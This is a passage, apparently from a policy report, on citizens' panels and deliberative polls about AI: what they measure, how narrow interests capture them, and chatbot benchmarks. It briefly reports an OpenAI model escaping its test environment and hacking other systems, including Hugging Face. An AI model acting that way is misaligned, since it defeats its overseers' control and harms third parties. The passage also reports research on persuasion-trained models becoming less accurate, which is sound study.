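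YouGov weighted both groups by traits such as age, gender and education, but this could not remove every difference. In Germany, participants and controls already disagreed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum, compared with three or fewer in each of the other countries.

#### What participants learned

Participants answered five factual questions about chatbots before and after the forum. Averaged over the five, their scores were:

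| Country | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 29.9% | 33.6% | 3.7 points |
| Germany | 36.4% | 47.8% | 11.4 points |
| Spain | 35.1% | 44.6% | 9.5 points |
| United States | 40.7% | 50.1% | 9.5 points |

In every country, participants improved most on the question about the meaning of "hallucination". In Germany, the share who answered it correctly rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. The organisers had sent everyone briefing materials that contained the answers to all five questions, but even after the forum, only about a quarter of Brazilian and American participants, and a fifth of Spanish participants, knew what kind of data language models learn from.

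Chang and colleagues give no scores for the control groups on these questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the forum. Some people look up an answer after seeing the question in a survey. The share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the surveys, so some may have learned from using one.

On questions with a single correct answer, scores rose as fewer people chose "don't know". Chang and colleagues suggest that participants were gaining new knowledge rather than correcting false beliefs. Participants may also have become more willing to guess. If 20 out of 100 people stop answering "don't know" and guess among four options, about five will be right by luck, which is more than the average gain in Brazil.

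#### Which opinions changed

The evidence on opinions is better because it includes the controls. Chang and colleagues compared opinions on 36 proposals in four countries, for 144 comparisons in total. Participants' opinions changed significantly more or less than the controls' in 30 of them, including 11 in Spain and only four in the United States. At the usual 5% level, about seven of the 144 would look significant even if the forum had no effect. The forum almost certainly changed some opinions, but a few of the 30 differences are probably due to chance.

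One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without informing them. Participants rated it on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and their support fell in every country:

| Country | Change among participants | Change after subtracting the controls' | Significant after subtraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | −1.15 | Yes |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.46 | No |
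| Spain | −0.70 | −0.49 | Yes |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.60 | Yes |

About half the German fall also occurred among people who had stayed at home, so without a control group the German result would have looked almost as strong as the Brazilian one.

The largest change among German participants, relative to the controls, was in support for chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country, which rose by a full point more than it did among the controls. Participants had started 0.7 points below the controls on this question. If a group's first answers are unusually low partly by chance, its second answers tend to be closer to the average, so the forum may not have caused all of the change.

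Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions also count as considered judgements, because participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. This is fair in principle, but an unchanged answer can come from someone who weighed every argument or from someone who ignored them all, and only a measure of people's reasons could tell them apart.

Participants also became more positive about AI in general, without becoming less critical of it. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in each country. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by over 11 points.

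### Other deliberative polls on AI

Meta held another forum in October 2024, this time on AI agents, with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 controls. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by Stanford's CDDRL, the research centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, says participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards but still struggled with technical ones, including those about hallucinations. Participants preferred agents that ask before remembering things about them.

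Agreement that AI will make people feel less lonely fell at this forum, but it had risen in all four countries in 2023. The two results don't contradict each other, because the countries, the technology and the briefing had all changed. The difference is still a reason not to treat one panel's conclusions as what informed people everywhere would think.

Keeping participants until the last survey can be difficult. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that only 271 of 570 people in the participant and control groups of an Indian poll completed the final survey. If the 299 who didn't complete it differed from those who did, even a large change between surveys could be misleading.

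In Norway, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues asked a panel whether public authorities should use AI to decide where refugees settle, help run a welfare-to-work programme, and inform parole decisions. According to the abstract in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, the poll included a control group, and participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. The researchers present this as experimental evidence that knowledge and support are linked. But participants received both information and discussion, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of knowledge.

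The American poll of October 2025 dealt with Colorado's law on algorithms that make or shape decisions about people in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. The law does not regulate generative AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists developers' legal duties among the topics, so this poll came closer to regulation than Meta's forums did. Including a separate Colorado group was a good idea because the law applies there, but with 52 people in that group, the poll could reliably detect only very large changes.

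A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to get a person's approval before finishing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports much the same. Neither report compares the participants with a control group, so it is unclear whether the discussion made them more open or they already held this view.

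#### How many questions concerned safety

None of the 38 proposals in Meta's 2023 forum addressed whether a company should train, test, release or withdraw a model given its risk. A few concerned possible harm to users, such as whether chatbots should refuse romantic relationships. The 19 proposals in 2024 were about consent, memory and human-like behaviour. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes a 550-person forum about privacy and wearable devices.

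The 2025 forum on agents came closer, because requiring a person's approval is a way of limiting risk. The Norwegian panel considered whether to use AI in decisions that can keep someone in prison. But both dealt with risks to individuals from particular uses, not the risk that a new model helps someone start an epidemic.

Evidence from these polls therefore applies to most AI safety decisions only by analogy. Participants can draw on their own experience when they judge how a chatbot talks to people, yet many still got basic facts about chatbots wrong after a weekend. A panel on catastrophic risk would have to think about tiny probabilities and listen to experts who disagree. But people rarely have fixed opinions on such questions, so good information may make more difference.

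Support for AI rose in several of these polls, and learning about the technology may well have calmed exaggerated fears. But the panels mostly discussed useful products and public services, and companies with a stake in AI sponsored several of them. The rise therefore doesn't show that a panel briefed on biological weapons would also become more positive.

### Is it the discussion or the reading?

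Members of a citizens' panel read a briefing, hear expert testimony, talk with strangers and know that somebody may act on the result. If reading the briefing produces most of the benefit, an organiser could send it to 5,000 people instead of paying for 60 to meet.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of the meeting itself in a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed two subjects, the expansion of the local airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half started with the airport and half with the taxes, and everyone answered a survey between the two discussions. At that point both halves had received the same briefing and gone to the same event, but each had formally discussed only one subject.

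Discussion barely changed opinions on the airport, a subject of heated local debate. It had a much larger effect on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about. If opinions about AI follow the same pattern, discussion would have little effect on whether people think AI is dangerous in general, and more on how they think a company should test a model before release. The discussion in the experiment included sessions with experts, though, so the results don't show that talking to other members caused the changes.

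Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022) also separated information from deliberation, in a national experiment in Tanzania on how the country should manage its natural gas. An organiser can do the same by adding a third group that receives the briefing but never meets. Suppose support for a 60-day wait rises by 4 points among controls, 10 points among people who only read the briefing, and 15 points among people who read it and attend the meeting. Reading then accounts for 6 points and the meeting for another 5.

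In the Habermas Machine experiments, reading one another's opinions was not enough to bring groups closer to agreement. But a group can agree on a mistake, so agreement does not show that its members are better informed.

### Group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that discussion reliably improves judgement. Under his "law of group polarisation", a group tends to end up with a more extreme version of the view it already leaned towards. He gives two main reasons. If most members favour caution, they will bring up more arguments for it than against it. Members also want the others to think well of them, so they shift towards the position the group seems to admire.

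Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado, where small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants moved further in the direction they already leaned, even in their private answers afterwards. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, replies that these groups lacked the features that make deliberation work, because their members were like-minded, had no balanced briefing or moderator, and tried to reach a joint verdict. A deliberative poll mixes people at random, presents both sides and records each person's opinion in a confidential survey. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), a team that includes Fishkin, examined small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found that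 they did not regularly move towards the extremes.

Sunstein and Fishkin can both be right, because they studied different kinds of groups. But random mixing only brings people into contact with opponents if there are enough of them, and on AI safety there may not be. If a panel reflects the 86% support for independent safety standards that Austin cites, a random table of eight has about a 30% chance (0.86⁸) of including nobody from the other 14%. An organiser could use the first survey to seat at least two dissenters at each table, or ask a moderator to present any missing arguments.

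Two parties may move closer together because they have learned the same facts or because they have heard the same one-sided expert, so less polarisation does not prove that they are better informed.

### Whether the changes last

If participants return to their old opinions within a week, they may only have been agreeing with the people around them. Fishkin and colleagues followed up America in One Room, a national deliberative poll held in the United States in 2019. About a year later, its participants still differed from the control group in whom they intended to vote for and how they voted. The researchers attributed this to greater political engagement. This is good evidence that a weekend of deliberation can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that participants would remember why a model needs more testing.

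Chang and colleagues surveyed people only before and after Meta's 2023 forum, so their results cannot show whether the changes lasted. A six-month follow-up survey on AI has to include the control group as well as the participants, because new models and incidents may have changed everyone's opinions by then.

Lasting change matters more when officials plan to cite a panel's answer for years as the informed view of the public than when a company or regulator acts on it immediately.

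### DeliberationBench

Some researchers trust deliberative polls enough to use them to judge AI. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) addresses the problem that chatbots change people's political opinions and people disagree about which changes are good. It tests whether a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll on the same question did.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, which covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and the chatbot questions from Meta's 2023 forum. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person a topic and one of six AI models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel.

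The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change with the change in the original poll. The two were positively related for both the chatbot questions and the other political questions, but not in the travel group. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

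In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but it hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but they did not test this explanation.

If ten minutes with a chatbot moves opinions in roughly the same direction as a deliberative poll, much of the movement may come from information rather than from discussion with other people. Contact with opponents may instead explain why the parties move closer together. This evidence is only suggestive, because the polls and the chatbot experiment used different participants in different years.

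Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* openly states the assumption behind the benchmark, that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. If a poll's briefing left out an important argument, a chatbot that left out the same argument would score well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no briefing is free of bias. They also warn that old polls go out of date, and that a chatbot could sometimes inform people better than a poll did.

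The chatbot half of the benchmark is also imprecise. It uses the American results from Meta's forum, where only four of 36 changes differed significantly from the controls', so many of the others could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this noise makes the match between polls and chatbots look weaker than it is.

DeliberationBench is most useful for detecting problems. An organiser could use it to check whether a chatbot pushes opinions in an unusual direction before letting panel members question it. A model with a good average could match the polls on taxes and climate and still mislead people about the one question that affects its maker's profits. Hewitt and colleagues recommend looking at large differences case by case, especially where they benefit the company behind the model.

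Using panels to check chatbots cannot show that the panels were well informed, and it would be circular to then treat a chatbot's agreement with a panel as evidence that the panel was.

### What to measure, and when to decide

Organisers should decide what to measure before sending invitations. Otherwise they may be tempted to ask 40 questions and report only the three whose answers changed.

1. **The main question.** Choose one or two opinions that matter for the decision, and publish them with the planned analysis. Report everything else as exploratory.
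2. **A control group.** Draw it by lot from the people who volunteered, and pay its members to complete every survey. With the switching rates from the invented example, an organiser needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points. With 60 in each group, the effect would have to be about 22 points.
3. **Factual questions.** Ask experts from opposing sides to agree on about ten facts that someone needs for this decision. Give the questions to the controls as well, and report "don't know" separately from wrong answers.
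4. **Reasons.** Ask everyone for the best argument on each side before and after, and have outsiders score the answers without knowing who wrote them or when.
5. **A briefing-only group.** Include one if the same process will run again, because it may show that a cheaper version works nearly as well.
6. **Dropouts.** Publish how many people left each group and how they had answered the first survey. Then recalculate the result on the assumption that none of them changed their minds.
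7. **A later survey.** Question participants and controls again after six months.
8. **An independent analyst.** Give the data to someone whom neither the organiser nor the sponsor can prevent from publishing.

A citizens' assembly of 60 people is too small for its organiser to measure most changes of opinion, so the organiser should spend the evaluation budget on the factual questions and members' written reasons.

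## Keeping narrow interests from taking control

If a sponsor chooses which facts a panel sees, the members can pass every test on those facts and still reach the answer the sponsor wanted. This is one form of *capture*, in which a group with a special stake controls a process so that it serves the group instead of the people the process is supposed to represent.

Developers have the most obvious interest in a panel's decision, because they profit from a release, but other groups have interests too. A rival that is six months behind gains if a panel makes the leader wait. A campaign group may need alarming findings to raise money, and its funders may have settled on their conclusion years ago. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, expects that schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies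 would also lobby such a regulator, because AI threatens their business. The firms that run panels have a stake as well, since they want the next contract. An organiser should apply the same rules to all these groups, including those she agrees with.

Interest groups rarely need bribes to capture a policy process. In a study published in 2024, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences AI policy. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials discuss, and 13 named advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. These counts don't measure how often each channel changes a rule. Still, agenda-setting happens before a panel meets, so the early steps deserve at least as much scrutiny as the final vote.

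Observers can also easily mistake agreement for capture. If a panel recommends what a company wanted, its members may simply have found the company's arguments better. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group has not captured the regulator. An outsider therefore has to look for signs of capture at each step of the process.

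### Who pays

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine why each company did so, what participants were asked to discuss and what resulted. The choice of subject is probably the most revealing of these, because a sponsor that has picked the subject rarely needs to interfere with the discussion. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum, for example, never considered whether a company should release a model.

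Company money has advantages: many of these forums would not exist without it, and the sponsor can act on the result without asking anyone. Signs that a sponsor has captured a forum are usually in the contract. An outsider can check whether the sponsor may approve the questions, see the results before anyone else or stop their publication, and how much of the organiser's income comes from that sponsor.

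Funding can give narrow interests influence over policy. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risk, was funding the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. Congress lacked technical staff, but critics thought the fellows brought the foundation's priorities with them. A citizens' panel on pausing AI development would raise the same suspicion if Open Philanthropy paid for it.

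The best safeguard is a levy on all developers, held in a fund run by a public body, with the budget fixed before anyone chooses the question. Splitting the bill between opposing sides is second best, because they may still share some interests. Two rival developers may disagree about which of them should wait but agree that neither should be liable for damage. Whoever pays, the organiser should publish the contract and keep the right to publish everything else.

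### Who words the question

In 2023 the European Commission asked a panel of 150 randomly selected citizens what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question let members say how to develop this technology, but not whether the EU should support it at all. Petit and Oleart attended every session of this panel and of the Belgian panel on AI in early 2024. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they report that the Belgian organisers also took development for granted, asking for views on AI's "further evolution and development".

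Petit and Oleart accept that organisers have to narrow a subject. But a question is too narrow if it excludes an answer that the decision-maker could choose. If a company can delay a release, a panel that can only discuss the conditions of release is missing an option. A campaign group could bias a panel in the same way by asking how many months companies should pause, which excludes not pausing at all.

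To prevent this, the organiser can ask people on opposing sides to approve the wording, and publish the earlier drafts with the name of whoever asked for each change. She should also let the members add an option by majority vote. This takes some time, but it protects against an omission that neither side noticed or both sides wanted.

### Who writes the briefing

A briefing can be accurate in every sentence and still steer its readers through its choice and order of examples. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows how professionals look for the most effective version of a message. In July and August 2026, the research firm played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened so that researchers could see which passages they liked.

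The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them. Engagious recommends starting with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covering the Hugging Face incident, catastrophe and finally regulation.

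The firm gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. It also tested an optimistic script about AI and found its arguments weak, but a developer's own consultants might have written a better one. The incident is real and belongs in an honest briefing, but a writer who knows which order works best can produce a persuasive text without saying anything false.

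The briefing for the virtual worlds panel listed trying on clothes online as the first benefit, ahead of uses in medicine and education. The Belgian organisers provided no briefing at the start, but handed out a list of books, films and television series that included *Black Mirror*, a book by Microsoft's president and another by the head of Microsoft AI. Members still got their first impressions from other sources, so leaving out the briefing did not make the process neutral.

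To check whether the order of the briefing affects members' answers, the organiser can give half of them a version that starts with the benefits and the other half a version that starts with the risks. If their first answers differ a lot, the order partly explains the difference, and the organiser should tell the members so before they vote. Each side should also write one page on what the briefing leaves out.

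### Which experts appear

Most speakers at the virtual worlds panel were Commission staff. Academics were the next largest group, followed by company representatives and IT consultants. The carmaker Renault sent its director for the "industrial metaverse", and the organisers played a three-minute promotional film from the company without offering another view. Panel members got little information about the speakers' interests.

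More than 40 experts contributed to the Belgian panel, but Petit and Oleart found no trade unions among them and no critics from groups that campaign on data rights or labour. The organisers also changed the line-up for the last session because they thought members had become too critical of AI. This is a clear sign of capture, and it would be just as clear if a safety group brought in a more frightening speaker because members seemed too relaxed.

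Both panels reached conclusions close to existing EU policy. Of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds, only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation. Petit and Oleart attribute this to the way the organisers framed the subject, and argue that the panels served the interests of big technology companies. The framing explanation is plausible, but there was no second panel with different speakers to compare, and some members may simply prefer incentives to fines. Petit and Oleart document speakers and material from companies, but no instructions from a technology company about what the panels should conclude. The organisers may have steered the members towards official policy without outside pressure.

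An organiser can fix the speaker list before the first session, let each side choose its own speakers, and allow later changes only when members ask for them. Speakers should declare grants from foundations as well as payments from companies. Someone has to enforce rules on conflicts of interest, even for official posts. In September 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's choice of its new AI envoy, though this is not a finding against him. Transparency International EU, which had raised concerns about his interests together with three other groups, announced the inquiry in a press release (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

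### Who volunteers

Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 randomly chosen people to join a panel on whether a company may release a model. A group that wants to stop the release makes up 2% of the population. It tells its members to accept if invited, and half of those invited do, compared with 4% of everyone else.

| | Organised group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
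| Opt-in rate | 50% | 4% | 4.9% |
| Volunteers | 100 | 392 | 492 |
| Expected seats in a simple draw | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Seats in proportion to the population | 1 | 59 | 60 |

The activists can expect about 12 of the 60 seats, though chance would usually put the number between 7 and 18. If the other 48 members split evenly, the activists' 12 votes turn a tie into a majority of 36 to 24. If members are seated at random in groups of eight, about 85% of the groups will include at least one activist who has rehearsed the arguments. The same arithmetic would apply to employees and shareholders of the company who wanted the release to go ahead.

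The organiser wouldn't notice the group from the response rate, since 4.9% is only slightly higher than the 4% she would have got without it. Demographic quotas don't help either. If the group's members resemble the population in age, sex and education, they make up about a fifth of the volunteers in every category, so they still get about a fifth of the seats. They could get even more by recruiting among early school leavers, who have a higher chance of a seat.

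The obvious remedy is a quota on attitudes. Suppose 20% of the population wants to stop the release, including everyone in the organised group. The organiser asks all volunteers for their opinion and reserves 12 seats, or 20%, for opponents of the release:

| | Seats for the organised group | Seats for other opponents | All opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the population | 1 | 11 | 12 |
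| No quota on attitudes | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Quota, and everyone answers honestly | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Quota, and the group hides its opinion | 11 | 12 | 23 |

If everyone answers honestly, the quota restores the balance of opinion. But the organised group still holds seven of the 12 seats reserved for opponents of the release, so most of the opponents' representatives are activists. If the group's members claim not to object to the release, they compete for the other 48 seats and win about 11 of them, while unorganised opponents fill the 12 reserved seats. The panel then has more opponents than it would without the quota.

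Attitude quotas still seem worth having, because most volunteers have no reason to lie about their views and people care whether their representatives share their own. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,151 people chose which of two imaginary candidates would represent them better. Political alignment mattered far more to them than demographic traits. When the candidates' politics were not shown, concern about climate change mattered most for a climate assembly. A British panel on energy demand set targets for both political alignment and concern about climate change, according to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026).

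That panel also had to replace seven members partway through, and it used market research methods to find people with the particular traits it needed. Narrow interests can gain influence through replacements, which is easy to overlook. Activists are probably less likely to drop out than other members, so their share tends to grow. If 10 of the other 48 members leave and nobody replaces them, the group's 12 seats rise from 20% to 24% of the panel. In *Alternates, Assemble!*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) study how to choose stand-ins who keep a panel representative.

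The most effective protection is persuading more ordinary people to take part. If better pay, childcare and personal calls raised everyone else's opt-in rate from 4% to 20%, 1,960 other people would volunteer, and the group could expect three seats instead of 12. The organiser can also ask volunteers whether they work for, hold shares in or campaign with an organisation that has a stake. She could exclude paid staff and limit declared activists to their share of the population. Excluding everybody with a strong opinion would go too far, because part of the public has strong opinions.

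### Lying about traits

Volunteers could lie about their attitudes, among other things, and no register records most people's opinions. In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed that lying volunteers can very easily exploit the LEXIMIN selection algorithm, because it does not limit how high the highest chances of selection become. A volunteer who guesses which rare combination of traits the panel needs can claim to have it, and his chance of a seat may rise to almost 100%.

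An algorithm can prevent this by minimising the highest chance, but then many honest volunteers get no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, therefore propose a measure called Goldilocks, which penalises both extremes:

score = highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance.

The algorithm searches for the lottery with the lowest score, and γ sets the weight given to the lowest chance. Suppose γ is 1 and the average chance is 12%. If chances run from 6% to 24%, the score is 2 + 2 = 4. If one volunteer is certain of a seat and the lowest chance is still 6%, the score rises to about 8.3 + 2 = 10.3, so the algorithm would choose the first lottery over this one.

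A large pool of volunteers also makes lying less worthwhile. When the pool contains many people with each combination of traits, Baharav and Flanigan prove that *c* liars working together can raise one member's chance of selection by at most an amount proportional to √c/n, where *n* is the number of volunteers. This limit halves if the pool doubles, and doubles if the number of liars quadruples. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to the best possible value for both the highest and the lowest chance. de Azevedo and Gölz prove that drawing uniformly from all valid panels also gives liars as little advantage as possible, under similar assumptions. They add that an unpredictable result makes bribery harder, since nobody can tell in advance whom to bribe.

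These results concern false answers, though. In the example without a quota on attitudes, the organised group got its 12 seats by answering truthfully and turning up. No selection algorithm can detect that, because the group's members look like everyone else in the data.

### Influence between sessions

Most assemblies meet over several weekends, and in the weeks between, anyone can try to persuade the members at home. Until recently a lobbyist had to find each member and start a conversation, but now many members will start one themselves by asking a chatbot about the subject.

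Hewitt and colleagues compared six chatbots with deliberative polls and found that all six changed people's opinions in much the same way. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that none of them had a slant of its own on the topics discussed. But those topics did not include whether to restrict the companies that made the chatbots.

A model built to persuade is a greater worry. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign group or a company could offer panel members such a model as a free research assistant, and the members would probably find it helpful.

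The organiser could not enforce a ban on chatbots in members' homes, so it is more practical to keep members' names confidential until the panel has finished and ask them to report anyone who contacts them about the subject. The organiser can also give members access to several models from competing companies, and have experts from opposing sides check any claim a member brings back from a chatbot. If one company's model gives a noticeably different answer about a rule that would affect that company, the organiser should tell members.

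### Consultations without a lottery

In the worked example, the organised group could have supplied at most 200 volunteers, because only 200 of its members received a letter. In an open consultation, any number of its members could respond.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by large broadband companies produced 8.5 million comments. It had paid marketing firms to find people who supported repeal, but most of the firms made up the supporters' consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million comments under invented names.

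The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. When a sponsor pays contractors for each supporter they find, the contractors can report false support without the sponsor asking them to.

Many of the false comments of 2017 had the same or very similar wording, which made them easier to find. AI removes that clue by writing each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments to a federal consultation on health insurance in Idaho, then told the government what he had done. His comments made up more than half of the total, and people who later saw samples could not tell them from human ones.

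Commercial services have since made this much easier. In June 2025 the air pollution regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the regulator's staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written. The sample is too small to estimate how many comments were false, and board members may have had other reasons for their vote. The deception lies in using people's names without their consent, and someone who uses AI to express an opinion they really hold has done nothing wrong.

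Narrow interests can also dominate a consultation by burying regulators in technical material. To study this, Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 American consultations related to AI and analysed the 2,664 long enough to contain real arguments. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, public bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

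The last word of that conclusion matters because a company that can explain its position in a private meeting has less need to support it with footnotes. The researchers also removed more than 10,000 short comments, most of them from individuals, and duplicates from mass campaigns, so their results cannot show whether submitting large numbers of false comments works.

A regulator can protect itself by judging comments on their arguments and not on how many there are. A good objection deserves the same answer whether it arrives once or 20,000 times. If the numbers will matter politically anyway, staff should ask a random sample of senders whether they wrote their comments. If 200 people reply and 30 deny having written, probably between 10% and 20% of the comments are fake, as long as those who replied are typical. Regulators who want to know what the public thinks should use a survey or a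 panel chosen by lottery instead.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they started in September 2024. About 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part. The code was published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Commission, describes it as the work of independent experts in a process open to many kinds of stakeholders.

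Critics say the companies that build the models had better access to the process than other participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation carried out with the German group LobbyControl, these companies attended their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could take part only in larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through an app, voted on one another's questions and reacted with emojis. Sources told the investigators that these organisations were promised the minutes of the company workshops but never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when participants heard that only minor changes were still possible.

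The investigation also obtained confidential lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft. Both companies asked the drafters, in identical words, to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks companies must assess to an optional list. The third draft included this change. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) similarly alleged privileged access in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, shortly before the code was finished.

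A Commission spokesman denied this, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This answer does not explain the separate workshops. A better defence would be that the drafters needed technical information only the developers had, and that the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers, which was true in the large meetings.

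Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on unnamed sources, so its account needs the same caution as a company's. The documents are stronger evidence than the interviews. Identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated. The third draft made the change they had asked for, but this does not prove that their request caused it, since the Commission was already trying to reduce the burden of regulation for its own reasons. The weakened provisions concerned discrimination and copyright, and companies still had to assess other risks, including loss of human control over AI.

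The Commission could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the minutes of every workshop within a week and giving each group equal time with the chairs. Developers could still have explained technical details in private, as long as the drafters recorded which changes they made afterwards and at whose request.

### Who summarises

Two outside consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, helped the Commission run the drafting. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these organisations also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank.

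Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman about the two consultancies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Ombudsman is also examining possible gaps between the AI Act and the code.

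Narrow interests have reason to target the summary, because few people compare it with the original. In a citizens' panel, members can check the summary themselves if the organiser lets them correct it. In a consultation with thousands of comments, the organiser can publish all of them and ask two people from opposing sides to read the same random 100. If both find an argument that the summary leaves out, the summary needs revising. The same test works for summaries written by AI, where it is needed even more because any bias in the model can affect how it summarises every comment.

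In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. The researchers had to decide which suggestions to remove, which to merge and how to reword the rest as training material, so a company was summarising instructions that the public had given it. Anthropic published many of these choices, and outsiders need at least that much to check them.

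### Who chooses what to act on

An institution that receives 20 recommendations can accept the five it had already planned and thank the public for them. Petit and Oleart found that the policy paper the Commission published after its virtual worlds panel mostly kept the panel's work separate and cited the recommendations where they supported the paper's own arguments. American agencies do something similar with public comments. Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text (cited in Tran and colleagues). Love argues that agencies cite comments largely to protect their rules in court.

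A pattern of decisions is a better sign of capture than a single rejection, since some recommendations are bad. For example, a company might adopt every proposal that requires no sacrifice and none that delays a release. To make such a pattern visible, the decision-maker can publish, before the panel's first session, what it would do without the panel. Anyone can then see which recommendations changed its plans.

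### Panels as a check on elites

The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks that the danger of capture should determine what panels are for. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), he argues roughly as follows:

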